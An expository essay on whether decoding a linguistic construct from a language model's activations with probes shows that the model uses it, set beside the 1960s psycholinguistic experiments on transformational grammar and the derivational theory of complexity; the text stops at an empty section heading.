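# Does finding a theorist's construct inside a neural network show that the network uses it?

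## The inference and the terms it needs

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network contains. A researcher picks a property from a theory, such as a word's part of speech, and trains a small classifier to predict it from the network's internal activity. If the classifier predicts well, the researcher infers that the network contains that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two studies from 2015 and a burst of work on language-processing networks soon after. Safety researchers have since used it to look for truth and deception. Many papers also claim that the network uses the property. This is a much stronger claim, and psychologists made a very similar one in the 1960s, when they treated the rules of a theory of grammar as steps that listeners carry out.

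Grammatical subjects are a good first case. In "The chef chopped the onion", *chef* is the subject and *onion* is the object. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, tried to detect this distinction in BERT and GPT-2, two language models from 2018 and 2019 that are small by current standards. They trained a separate classifier for each stage of the model's processing, using 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns from annotated English text. On ordinary sentences, the classifiers did well from the earliest stage. But a classifier can do that well from word meaning alone, since chefs are more likely than onions to chop things. So they also tested sentences with the nouns swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". On these, the classifiers for early stages tended to label each noun by its usual role, and only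 those for later stages got the roles right. When the researchers scrambled the word order slightly, moving no word more than two places, and trained new classifiers on the result, accuracy on nouns in unusual roles fell to about chance.

This is good evidence that word order affects how the model encodes a noun, and that the effect appears gradually. But the three write in their abstract that the experiments "highlight how models use context". None of the experiments measured what BERT or GPT-2 did with the information, because the classifiers read only the models' internal activity, not their predictions. The word "use" is probably loose phrasing here, but it can matter a lot when the property is deception instead of subjecthood.

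### Networks, activations and probes

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. A language model is a network that predicts words. It represents text as lists of numbers, one for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A layer is one stage of the calculation, which combines and transforms the lists from the previous stage to produce new ones. Inside each layer of BERT or GPT-2, components called attention heads carry information from one word's list to another's, and each head gives some words more weight than others. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how training sets the adjustable numbers. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. GPT-2 was trained this way, while BERT was trained to fill in hidden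 words.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. In the standard small version of BERT, this list has 768 entries for each word at each of 12 layers. Nobody assigned those entries meanings such as "subject".

The label comes from a theory. A construct is an entity or operation, such as a noun phrase, a transformation or a belief, that a theorist posits to describe a domain. Belinkov points out that researchers have to choose a property before they can train a classifier for it, and that in practice they choose properties that already have annotated data. A high score is therefore evidence about a construct the researchers chose beforehand, and cannot show whether the network sorts sentences by some other property that no linguist has named.

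A probe is a classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a construct from activations while the network itself stays fixed. In Belinkov's notation the network is a function $f$ from an input $x$ to a prediction $\hat{y}$, and $f_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$. The probe is a second function $g$, from $f_l(x)$ to a guess $\hat{z}$ about the construct. The simplest probe for a two-way distinction is linear:

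$$g(h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad h = f_l(x)$$

The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight from $w$, adds the results and a bias $b$, and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the noun is a subject. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The probes for BERT and GPT-2 were slightly more powerful. They had 64 intermediate units, so they could pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses.

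In this set-up, a construct is decodable only relative to a kind of probe, a data set and a level of accuracy, so "subjects are decodable from layer 8" is shorthand that leaves out all three. The probe's score is also computed without $\hat{y}$, the output the network was built to produce. Belinkov regards this disconnect as a main limitation of probing, and observes that early work largely assumed that the model uses what the probe finds.

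### The four steps

Written out in full, the inference from a successful probe to a claim about behaviour looks like this.

1. *Construct C is decodable from the activations.* This breaks if the probe owes its accuracy to what it memorised from its own training examples.
2. *So the network represents C.* This breaks if the activations carry only something that tends to accompany C.
3. *So the network uses C to produce its behaviour.* This breaks if the state that carries C has no effect on the output.
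4. *So claims about C predict, explain or make safe what the network does.* This breaks if the network uses C only under the conditions that the researchers happened to test.

Hardly anyone asserts all four steps at once, but they accumulate across papers. For example, *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) cites earlier work, including probing studies, as evidence that models like BERT "represent subjecthood". This is the step from decodable to represented. The next sentence of the paper raises the right doubt, which is whether the model represents the abstract subject or relies on the words.

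In *Deep Subjecthood*, one of the studies behind that statement, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT in 24 languages, with 1,012 subject nouns and 1,012 object nouns in each. In the best layers, accuracy passed 90% for most languages. But the probes relied on animacy, or whether the noun names a living thing. With grammatical role held constant, an animate noun was 16% more likely to be classified as a subject. The team concluded that the model does not encode subjecthood in a purely syntactic way.

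Whether this makes the second step fail depends on the theory of what a subject is. If a subject is a position in a sentence's structure, the probe has found a mixture of the construct and a correlate. But some linguists hold that subjecthood is a matter of degree and is made up of things like agency and being the topic of the sentence. On their view, the mixture may be the construct. The probe's results cannot settle that dispute, because both sides can accept them.

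The word "represents" is also ambiguous. Millière draws on a philosophical account in which an activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information to succeed at the task, and the pattern can sometimes misrepresent the feature. On this account use is part of representation, so a probe alone never establishes that a network represents anything. Other writers mean only that the activations carry the information, in which case "the network represents C" adds very little to "C is decodable". Either meaning is acceptable, but the inference looks stronger than it is when a paper relies on the weak meaning to reach the second step and its readers assume the strong meaning to reach the third.

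### What "used" means, and four separate questions

A network uses C, in the sense that matters here, if the state that carries C plays a causal part in producing the network's normal outputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, spell out the difference between this and decodability with the example of refusal, the behaviour of a model that declines a harmful request. Let $h$ be the activation at some layer and $y$ the model's response. A probe supports the claim that

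$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y),$$

which means that knowing the activation helps to predict whether the model refuses. Use requires something about

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})),$$

the probability of refusal when a researcher reaches in, replaces $h$ with another value $\tilde{h}$, and lets the rest of the calculation run. Such a deliberate change to an internal state is an intervention. The two quantities can differ because an earlier layer may have computed something else that drives both the activation and the refusal. In that case the activation predicts refusal perfectly well and changing it does nothing.

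According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention can support the claim that changing this state changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, the prompts people devise to get round a model's refusals. The claim about new jailbreaks would be the fourth step. The word "normal" in the definition matters too, because a researcher can push an activation to a value that the network never reaches by itself, and the result may be weak evidence of how the network ordinarily works.

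It helps to split the inference into four questions that need different evidence:

- Does C fit the network's behaviour?
- Can a probe decode C from the activations?
- Does the state that carries C matter causally?
- Is that state C, or only something correlated with C?

For grammatical subjects, there is at least partial evidence on each. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, supply some on the first and third. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where *blooming* suits the flower and *made* suits the bed, and scored its preference. A score of 1 means GPT-2 chooses as it would after "The flower is", and 0 means it chooses as it would after "The bed is". GPT-2 averaged 0.94. This behaviour fits the construct, because GPT-2 continues the sentence as though the flower were the subject.

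The causal test used four attention heads that earlier researchers had picked out because they reliably link a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend only to the wrong noun. If GPT-2 depended on these heads to find the subject, the score should have dropped below 0.5, but it dropped only to 0.72. They also did the same to random sets of four other heads. The chosen heads did not have a significantly larger effect than the random ones on the measure based on word pairs. They did have a significantly larger effect, though not by a wide margin, on a measure that covers every possible next word. So these heads track subjects very well but seem to matter only a little. This does not show that GPT-2 makes no use of subjects, because, as Timkey and Linzen suggest, the same information may reach the output by other routes. The study also covers only one small model and one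 type of English sentence.

A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a network does not use a state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the activation that belong to the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them did not change the answer.

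The fourth question is the easiest to forget, because an experiment can seem finished once it has found a causal effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role because the same effect may be consistent with several accounts of what the component does. A state that helps GPT-2 choose *blooming* could stand for the subject, the first noun, or whatever the sentence is about. To tell which, researchers need sentences in which the subject, the first noun and the topic differ.

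### Active, passive and the 1960s

The passive is one such case, and it was also a favourite of the theory that psychologists tested in the 1960s. Noam Chomsky developed transformational grammar in the late 1950s. One part of it is a set of phrase structure rules, which build a sentence out of nested groups of words. A tiny set is enough for the chef:

- Sentence → Noun Phrase + Verb Phrase
- Verb Phrase → Verb + Noun Phrase
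- Noun Phrase → *the* + Noun

These rules yield [[the chef] [chopped [the onion]]]. The brackets mark the sentence's phrase structure, and the subject is the noun phrase directly under the sentence, outside the verb phrase.

Now take "The onion was chopped by the chef". It describes the same event with the nouns in opposite places. Transformational grammar accounts for the likeness by giving both sentences a common underlying form, the deep structure, in which the chef comes first and the onion follows the verb. A transformation is a rule that turns one such structure into another. The passive transformation, in simplified form, is

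$$\text{NP}_1 + \text{V} + \text{NP}_2 \;\rightarrow\; \text{NP}_2 + \textit{be} + \text{V-}\textit{en} + \textit{by} + \text{NP}_1$$

where NP is a noun phrase, V a verb and V-*en* its past participle. The result, close to what a speaker pronounces, is the surface structure. The active sentence reaches its surface structure without this rule.

"Subject" now has two meanings. The onion is the passive sentence's surface subject, and the chef is its subject in deep structure. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes on multilingual BERT without using passive sentences, then tested them on the subjects of passive sentences. The probes did not clearly classify these as either subjects or objects, so the property they had learned to detect did not cleanly match either meaning.

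The theory also contains two different sorts of construct. One is the structural description, which is the brackets and labels that a grammar assigns to a sentence. The other is the rules, including transformations, that generate this description. A listener or a network might arrive at the right brackets without performing any transformations.

Psychologists in the 1960s looked for evidence of the transformations. According to *Syntacticians have effectively used just one kind of probe* (2014), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, they followed a suggestion by Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller and tried to correlate grammatical models with how hard sentences are to process or how quickly children acquire them. The simplest version, the derivational theory of complexity, predicts that a sentence is harder the more operations its derivation needs. Evidence accumulated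 against it. In a history of the episode, Fortis calls the subsequent split between linguistics and psychology a "divorce".

Transformational grammar captured real regularities in which sentences speakers accept and how those sentences relate to one another, but it was a poor guide to what happens in a listener's head from one moment to the next. The psychologists who tested it also needed a linking hypothesis, an assumption that ties a construct to something measurable. They linked transformations to processing difficulty. Researchers today link a construct to probe accuracy instead, and that assumption is just as open to question.

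The analogy's main limit is that experimenters in the 1960s could change the sentence and time the response, but could not edit a speaker's internal states. Researchers can edit a network's internal states, and Millière notes that even reading them is far more direct than anything current brain imaging offers.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, performed such an edit with an active and a passive sentence. They used three models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, from which linear probes could already read the subject, verb and object of simple sentences. One prompt began by stating that the linguist will see the student and ended with "the student will be seen by the". The second prompt was the same, but with an actor in place of the linguist. They copied a single activation from the first run into the second and checked whether the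 answer moved from *actor* towards *linguist*. It did when they copied the activation at the subject noun in early layers, or at the last word of the prompt in late layers.

Zhang and McCoy may be right to describe what they moved as a word bound to the role of subject. But in these prompts the linguist is the first noun, the subject of the active sentence, and the one who does the seeing in both sentences. The experiment therefore shows that the state matters, but not which of these three properties it represents.

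## Transformational grammar tested as a model of sentence processing

The psychologists who took up transformational grammar had only sentences, timers and memory tests to work with. *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics* (Fortis, 2023) traces how George Miller, who brought the theory into psychology, came to it. In a 1951 book, Miller treated speech largely as a matter of probabilities, with each word making some next words more likely than others. By 1960 he had dropped this view because he agreed with Chomsky that people can produce an unlimited range of sentences, and that a device that only chains words by probability is not a realistic model of that ability.

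Miller's 1960 book with Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram was mainly about goal-directed behaviour. The three explained it as a hierarchy of small routines, each of which tests a situation, acts on it and tests again, much as a computer program calls subroutines. Transformations fitted this account easily because they looked like another way of manipulating symbols. They also appealed to researchers who measured response times, because a transformation seemed like an operation that should take time.

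In 1963, Miller and Chomsky suggested testing the theory by checking whether people's performance on transformed sentences depended on the nature, number and complexity of the transformations. *The role of grammars in models of language use* (Berwick and Weinberg, 1983) quotes the passage, which says that such a dependence would make a transformational model of the language user more plausible.

### What the theory predicted

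Fodor, Bever and Garrett (1968), in *The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition*, reviewed the experiments that followed and added their own, in a report for the US Air Force. They also gave the hypothesis an exact form. Take a grammar $G$ and a sentence $S$, and let $N_G(S)$ be the number of rules that $G$ needs to generate $S$. The derivational theory of complexity, in its strongest form, is the claim that this number indexes how hard the sentence is:

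$$N_G(S_1) > N_G(S_2) \;\Rightarrow\; S_1 \text{ is harder than } S_2,$$

and two sentences with the same number are equally hard, other things being equal. One could count every rule, or only the transformations, or the elementary operations inside each transformation. For the experiments in question, according to Fodor and colleagues, all these counts lead to the same predictions.

The prediction follows from a model of listening called analysis by synthesis. The listener uses the grammar to generate candidate sentences, each with its structural description, and compares them one by one with what she heard. When a candidate matches, she stops, and the rules that produced it give her the structure of the sentence. With suitable precautions, this procedure always finds the right structure eventually. If every rule takes some time to apply, sentences with longer derivations should take longer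 to understand.

Other models make the same prediction. A listener might run the rules backwards from the surface structure, or might perform some other mental operation corresponding to each rule. The experiments therefore tested a family of models rather than the grammar itself, which specifies the structural descriptions a listener has to reach but not how she reaches them. To predict processing time from the grammar, a psychologist has to assume that the listener performs the operations one at a time and that each takes a fixed amount of time. These assumptions are the linking hypothesis, and no linguistic evidence supports them.

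### The early successes

Miller, Kathryn McKean and Dan Slobin first used a pencil-and-paper test. They gave people two columns of sentences and asked them to match each sentence in one column with its transformed partner in the other, such as "Jane liked the old woman" with "The old woman was liked by Jane". People took longer when the partners differed by two transformations than when they differed by one.

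This method mixed the time spent transforming a sentence with the time spent looking for its partner. Miller and McKean (1964) separated the two. A sentence appeared on a screen, and the participant transformed it mentally, then pressed a button that stopped a timer and brought up the list to search. Miller and McKean estimated the time for the transformation by subtracting from this time the time people took when no transformation was necessary.

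Turning a simple active sentence into a negative took 1.13 seconds, and turning it into a passive took 1.43 seconds. If people performed the two operations one after the other, making a sentence both negative and passive should have taken 1.13 + 1.43 = 2.56 seconds. The measured time was 2.74. The agreement is also good when the calculation includes all six conditions of the experiment. Negating a sentence, whether active or passive, took 1.40 seconds on average, and making it passive took 1.65, for a sum of 3.05. The two conditions that required both changes averaged 3.12.

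One of the two conditions in that average, changing an active sentence to a negative passive, took 2.74 seconds. The other, changing a negative sentence to an affirmative passive, took 3.50. Miller and McKean counted two operations for each, yet the times differed by three quarters of a second, more than half the time a typical transformation took.

Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock (1965) measured memory instead of time. Participants heard a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, and had to repeat the sentence and then as many of the words as they could. A sentence that took up more room in memory should leave less for the words. On average, people recalled 5.27 words after simple active sentences, 4.67 after questions, 4.55 after passives, 4.44 after negatives, 4.02 after passive questions and 3.48 after negative passives.

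Here too the effects nearly add up. The question form reduces recall by 0.60 words and the passive by 0.72, so a passive question should allow recall of 3.95 words, close to the observed 4.02. When Fodor and colleagues group the sentence types by number of transformations, the means are 5.27 for none, 4.52 for one and 3.77 for two, a drop of 0.75 each time. These results strongly suggest that people were storing transformations.

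However, this neat result depends partly on what counts as a single transformation. Negative questions, such as "Hasn't the secretary typed the paper?", are in the group with one transformation. If they count as a question plus a negation, they should leave 3.84 words, but they left 4.39. That is more than the 4.30 for emphatic sentences, which have only one transformation on any count.

Other studies supported the same conclusion. Jacques Mehler showed people lists of eight sentences and asked them to recall the lists over five trials. They remembered simple active sentences best, sentences with one transformation next best, and sentences with several worst. Sentence length did not explain the pattern, since a question like "Did the boy eat the apple?" was harder to recall than an ordinary statement of the same length.

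Lee McMahon asked people whether statements such as "5 precedes 13" were true. They took slightly longer to judge passives than actives, and much longer to judge negatives than either. But negation was the quickest transformation to perform in Miller and McKean's experiment. If each transformation takes a fixed amount of time, negation should not be the quickest in one task and the slowest in another. Fodor and colleagues suspected that meaning plays a large part when people judge truth. If so, at least some of McMahon's times measured something other than the undoing of a transformation.

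### Where the count failed

Nearly all of these results came from three transformations: passive, negative and question. When psychologists tried others, the correlation mostly disappeared.

Fodor, James Jenkins and Sol Saporta tested this with comparative sentences. In the grammar of the time, "John swims faster than Bob swims" is closest to the underlying structure. Deleting the second verb gives "John swims faster than Bob", and then inserting a form of *do* gives "John swims faster than Bob does". If each operation adds difficulty, the sentences should get harder in that order. But people took longest to recognise the full form and were equally quick with the other two. The full form has as many words as the version with *does*, so length doesn't explain the result.

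The position of the verb particle had no significant effect on recognition times, even though "John phoned the girl up" needs a transformation that "John phoned up the girl" does not. In a pilot experiment based on the same reasoning as Savin and Perchonock's task, people had to identify a tone they had heard before the sentence. They did this equally well for both word orders, and equally well for the passive "The bus driver was fired after the wreck" and the non-passive "The bus driver was nervous after the wreck".

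The model also failed on auxiliary verbs. Miller and McKean compared sentences like "Joe warned the boy" and "Joe had been warning the boy" and expected the time to increase with the complexity of the verb. It did not, except that adding *had* was much easier than any other change. Mehler tested recall with a wider range of auxiliaries, up to "could have been hitting". If people found the longer forms more complex, their mistakes should have tended to drop parts of them, as they often did with transformations, but 155 errors made the auxiliary simpler and 157 made it more complicated.

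A defender could reply that phrase structure rules, which build deep structure, introduce the auxiliary, and that only transformations take a listener time. Fodor and colleagues found this hard to justify because they saw phrase structure rules as a restricted kind of transformation, made from the same elementary operations. If one kind of rule takes time, the other should too.

The most influential failure of the model's predictions came in Slobin's 1966 experiment, because it tested the passive itself. He showed people pictures and asked whether a sentence described them correctly. Some of his passives were reversible, such as "The boy was hit by the girl", where either child could do the hitting. Others were not, such as "The flowers are being watered by the girl". Both kinds contain the passive transformation, so both should have taken longer to judge than their active counterparts. People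 took longer on the reversible passives, but they judged the others as quickly as the actives.

Someone could verify the sentence about the flowers without undoing any transformation, because only the girl could be doing the watering. This shortcut doesn't work for the sentence about the boy and the girl, where either could be acting on the other.

### Sentences within sentences

Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett then set out to test the theory against an alternative. Their material, which the 1968 report describes in full, was the self-embedded sentence, in which one clause sits in the middle of another:

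"The pen the author the editor liked used was new."

"The pen the author the editor liked used was new" means that the editor liked the author, the author used the pen, and the pen was new. Most people find such sentences very hard, which leaves room to detect the effect of anything that helps. A longer form is "The pen which the author whom the editor liked used was new". The grammar of the time derived the short form from the long one by deleting the relative pronouns *which* and *whom*. The short form therefore has two more transformations, so the derivational theory predicts that it is harder.

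Fodor and Garrett expected the same result for a different reason. They thought of a relative pronoun as a clue to the sentence's structure. When a listener hears a noun phrase, then *whom*, then another noun phrase, she can guess that the second noun phrase is the subject of a later verb and the first is its object. Without the pronoun, "The pen the author the editor" could just as well be the start of a list.

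In Experiment 1, ten MIT students heard nine sentences without the pronouns, and another ten heard them with the pronouns. The reader kept the intonation flat. After each sentence the students restated it in their own words, because earlier trials had shown that people could repeat these sentences without understanding them. They had five attempts at each. The score was the mean number of subject–object relations they got right per attempt, divided by the median delay in seconds before they began to speak. Fodor and Garrett excluded one sentence, about a policeman stopping a boy on a bicycle, from the analysis because the students insisted it was meaningless.

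All eight remaining sentences were easier with the pronouns. The mean score rose from 0.37 to 0.66, a statistically significant difference. So far both explanations survive, and there are others. The pronouns may have changed how the reader spoke the sentences, or helped listeners to divide them into parts, or simply given them more time. Four more experiments tried to separate these possibilities. The mean scores over the eight sentences were:

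| How the sentences were presented | No pronouns | With pronouns | No pronouns, two adjectives added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard, flat intonation | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Heard, expressive intonation | 0.50 | 0.64 | – |
| Heard, flat, silence in place of the pronouns | 0.37 | – | – |
| Read from a card for three seconds | 0.56 | 0.73 | about 0.54 |

Expressive reading helped the group whose sentences lacked pronouns, but the pronouns still gave an advantage. Fodor and Garrett also spliced blank tape into the recordings where the pronouns would have been, about a third of a second for the first pronoun and a quarter of a second for the second, but the extra time did not change the scores. The pronouns also helped people who read the sentences from cards, so the effect was not limited to listening.

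Experiment 5 tested the derivational theory itself. Fodor and Garrett added an adjective to each of the first two noun phrases and left the pronouns out, which gave sentences like "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed". In the grammar of the time, "the tired soldier" comes from a separate underlying sentence, "the soldier is tired". One transformation turns this into a relative clause, "the soldier who is tired", a second deletes *who is*, and a third moves *tired* in front of the noun. The two adjectives therefore add six transformations to a sentence that already had two more than the version with pronouns.

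If deleting two pronouns lowers the score by 0.29 because it adds two transformations, then adding six more should lower it by about 0.86 at the same rate. The score was only 0.37 before those six were added, so the students should have understood almost nothing. Instead the mean rose to 0.48. In the version with cards, it fell by 0.02. Neither change was statistically significant, but neither looks like the predicted drop.

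### The lost clues

Fodor and colleagues concluded from this that transformations in general tend to remove the surface clues from which a listener could work out who did what to whom, because they move words around, delete them and break up phrases that belong together. A sentence with more transformations will therefore often be harder to understand, even if listeners never perform transformations. The number of transformations and the loss of clues normally increase together, so an experiment that varies only the number cannot show which of them causes the difficulty.

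Researchers who probed for grammatical subjects faced the same kind of problem with word meaning, and dealt with it by swapping the nouns. Fodor and Garrett added adjectives, which lengthen the derivation without changing the clues.

They proposed that listeners use heuristics instead of the rules, going fairly directly from surface clues to underlying relations. The heuristic for relative pronouns is roughly that when a noun phrase is followed by a relative pronoun and another noun phrase, the first is the object and the second the subject of the same verb. A linguist would not call this a rule of grammar, since it does not generate sentences. It can also go wrong unless the listener knows which constructions each verb allows. In "The boy that the man wanted Joan to meet was ill", the heuristic would make the boy the object of "wanted", but the man wants Joan to meet the boy.

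The students' mistakes showed a trace of this. When they misunderstood a sentence, they nearly always kept to a subject-verb-object pattern. The exceptions were misreadings of the two sentences whose verbs, *like* and *know*, allow other patterns. Some students, for instance, took the sentence about the pen to mean that the editor liked the author to use it.

The team then varied only the verb. Participants paraphrased sentences such as "The box the man the child knew carried was empty", or the same sentence with *met* in place of *knew*. The derivation is equally long in both, but *know* can introduce a clause ("the child knew that…") and *meet* cannot. Someone who uses the verb to guess the underlying structure therefore has more possibilities to consider with *know*. When twenty people read twelve such pairs, they recovered on average 8.5 of 15 relations with the more flexible verb and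 9.9 with the simpler one, and the difference went the expected way in eleven pairs. When thirty people listened to revised sentences, the difference went the same way in ten pairs.

These last experiments are weaker than they look, because half of the sentences in the reading version were ambiguous with the flexible verb, and response delays showed no reliable effect in either version. They are still evidence for the proposal's positive account of what listeners do, whereas the adjective results only count against the derivational theory.

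Fodor and colleagues did not take any of this as evidence against Chomsky's grammar. They thought the structural descriptions were well supported and that only the case for the operations was in doubt.

### Counting again

The psychologists also had trouble deciding how many transformations a sentence has. Miller and McKean's experiment, which had worked well, is the best example.

In Chomsky's 1957 grammar, negative and passive were optional transformations of a common underlying structure, not of finished sentences. Someone who used the grammar to turn a negative sentence into a negative passive would therefore need three operations: undoing the negation to recover the underlying structure, applying the passive, and reapplying the negation. Turning a negative sentence into an affirmative passive would take only two, since the negation would not be reapplied. Miller and McKean had counted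 one operation for the first task and two for the second. Their participants' times matched these counts (1.87 seconds for the first task and 3.50 for the second), so the participants were not doing what the grammar describes.

Miller and McKean had also left a transformation out of their count. The negative of "Jane liked the old woman" is "Jane did not like the old woman", and the *did* requires a transformation of its own. According to Fortis, critics concluded from such miscounting that the results were not valid.

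Then the grammar changed. In the version of 1965, negative and passive sentences each have a marker in their deep structure, and the marker makes the transformation obligatory. If one counts every step, this does not help: Fodor and colleagues found that both of the disputed changes now needed four. But one can also count only the markers that have to go in or come out. To get from a negative to a negative passive, add one marker. To get from a negative to a passive, remove one and add another. The extra *did* no longer matters, because it comes in after deep structure. The three ways of counting give:

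| Change | Seconds | Miller and McKean's count | Every step, 1957 grammar | Markers changed, 1965 grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active to negative | 1.13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active to passive | 1.43 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passive to negative passive | 1.66 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative to negative passive | 1.87 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Active to negative passive | 2.74 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Negative to passive | 3.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

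The last column is identical to Miller and McKean's. Fortis writes that their results were defensible again, but as a measure of how complex the deep structures were rather than of transformations. The interpretation of the same six numbers had changed twice without a new experiment.

That is a reason for caution about the rescue. The column has only two values, and a psychologist who can choose both the grammar and what to count has a good chance of finding a match. A much simpler description also fits, in which participants may have compared the two surface forms, noticed that one or two features differed, and changed those. The times would then measure how people solve this particular puzzle and would have little to do with how they understand sentences.

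### How strong was the refutation?

The case against the derivational theory has weaknesses too. The groups were small, the experiment with tones was a pilot, and much of the evidence consists of failures to find a difference. An experiment with ten people per group could easily miss a small effect of moving a particle or expanding an auxiliary. The results for adjectives are less open to this objection because the theory predicted a very large effect. So are the results for comparatives, because the sentence with the fewest transformations was reliably the hardest.

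But these results also depend on how one counts transformations. Experiment 5 has six extra transformations only if "the tired soldier" comes from "the soldier who is tired". If a phrase structure rule can put an adjective directly in front of a noun, there are no extra transformations, and the experiment doesn't test whether they make sentences harder to process. Defenders of the theory can revise the grammar to explain away failures, just as they did to recover the success.

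Kenneth Forster and Ilmar Olbrei (1973) also challenged Slobin's result, using a different method in which people decided whether a sentence was intelligible and grammatical. People took significantly longer to judge passives than actives, and reversibility made no difference once the sentences were matched for plausibility. Perhaps people can avoid analysing the grammar when they have a picture to check, but not when they have to judge the grammar itself. If so, Slobin's experiment is weak evidence about how listeners analyse a passive when they do analyse it.

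Berwick and Weinberg asked what would follow if Slobin was right, without taking a side on whether he was. The prediction he tested rests on three assumptions: that the grammar is transformational, that its rules closely match the listener's operations, and that the operations happen one after another, each taking a fixed amount of time. If the prediction fails, at least one assumption is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. Fodor and colleagues gave up the close match. Joan Bresnan, a linguist, changed the grammar in 1978 so that each verb has a ready-made passive entry in the mental dictionary, and looking up a passive takes no longer than looking up an active. Berwick and Weinberg kept the transformations and allowed the listener to carry out two operations at once.

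Their model builds the surface structure and the deep structure side by side, and it can examine a few words before processing them. In "The eggplant was kissed", the model makes *the eggplant* the surface subject but does not yet add it to the deep structure, because *kiss* needs a living subject. When it reaches *was kissed*, it identifies the passive, then attaches the verb and makes *the eggplant* the deep object in a single step. This passive sentence takes the same total number of steps as an active one.

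In "The boy was kissed", no early cue shows that the sentence is passive, so the model first puts *the boy* in the deep subject position. When it detects the passive, it has to move *the boy*, which takes one additional step. The model therefore shows a delay only for reversible passives, as Slobin found, even though it performs the passive transformation every time.

This is a good answer to the claim that Slobin proved listeners do not use transformations, but it is much weaker as evidence that they do. In a footnote, Berwick and Weinberg explain how to accommodate Forster and Olbrei's results instead. If the model does not yet have information about which subjects a verb can take, every passive needs the additional step. Since the model can produce either pattern, finding one of them does not support it. Berwick and Weinberg acknowledged this, concluding that the evidence from sentence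 processing was neutral between the competing grammars. Replying to a critic, Berwick and Weinberg (1983) added that they were not wedded to any of the models in their article, since they had given no evidence for choosing between them.

Their argument also removes most of the original hypothesis's appeal. If several operations can take place in the time of one, researchers can no longer infer how many operations a sentence needed from how long it took to process. The extra operations require more machinery instead of more time, and nobody in the 1960s could measure that machinery.

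In the 1990s the linguist Colin Phillips went further and argued that the experiments had never refuted the theory. Psychologists had mostly lost interest in it. He thought Slobin's result was due to the task. He also thought that when Miller and McKean's operations were recounted to meet the critics' objection, the new count fitted the times better than the original. He had a stake in this, since he was defending the view that the grammar and the listener's processing system are the same thing. In *Derivational Order in Syntax*, Phillips and Lewis (2013) call his old slogan, "the parser is the grammar", misleading in several respects, though they still hold that people assemble the structure of a sentence in one consistent order, roughly from left to right.

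Phillips distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of the theory. The strong version, on which a sentence with more operations is always harder, is almost certainly false. "The first shot fired by the tired soldier bitten by the mosquito missed" contains two passives that the self-embedded version lacks, yet it is far easier to follow. On the weak version, each operation adds some difficulty, but other factors can outweigh it. Here the passives remove the self-embedding, which reduces the difficulty by much more than the two extra operations add.

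The weak version is compatible with nearly everything in this history, including the adjective results, if the adjectives helped listeners in some other way. Fodor and colleagues thought the adjectives might have added useful intonation to the recordings. But the weak version still needs positive evidence. The best it had was the steady rise in difficulty from sentences with no transformations to sentences with two, and the loss of surface clues predicts the same rise. To make the weak version credible, someone would have to settle on a grammar before counting operations, then show that difficulty still increases with their number when the surface clues, the meaning and the demands of the task stay the same.

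## Competence and performance in the study of language

The experiments of the 1960s counted against the idea that transformations are steps in listening. Whether they also counted against transformational grammar depends on what a grammar describes. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) gave what became the standard answer. A grammar describes a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of her language, and not her performance, which is her use of that knowledge on actual occasions.

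This grammar describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly, lives among people who all speak it the same way, and never forgets, gets distracted or makes a slip. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and the linguist has to work out from it which rules the speaker has mastered. Asking speakers doesn't settle the question, because they can't become conscious of most of the rules and their reports about them may be wrong.

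Chomsky counts the sentence "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" as grammatical but not very acceptable. Hardly anyone would say it, but the rules that produce it are the ordinary ones. Acceptability means how natural a sentence is and how quickly people understand it. It belongs to performance and depends on memory, intonation and style as well as on grammar. He argues that linguists couldn't write a rule to exclude such sentences. They also couldn't exclude them by limiting how often a rule applies, because a sentence can become just as clumsy when several different rules apply once each.

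To correct what he saw as a long-standing misunderstanding, Chomsky also wrote that a generative grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer". When linguists give the derivation of a sentence, "we say nothing about how the speaker or hearer might proceed" to construct that derivation.

On this reading, the failed experiments counted against the claim that listeners go through the derivation one step at a time, but that claim isn't part of the grammar. The grammar gives "The flowers are being watered by the girl" a deep structure in which the girl does the watering. A listener who works that out just from knowing that flowers don't water people has still recovered what the grammar specifies.

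But Chomsky treated the rules as more than a summary of which sentences are good. He wrote that speakers have internalised a generative grammar and put it to use, and that a reasonable model of language use will contain this grammar as a basic component. He left open how the model would use the grammar, and the psychologists had tried only the most direct possibility.

### The invitation of 1963

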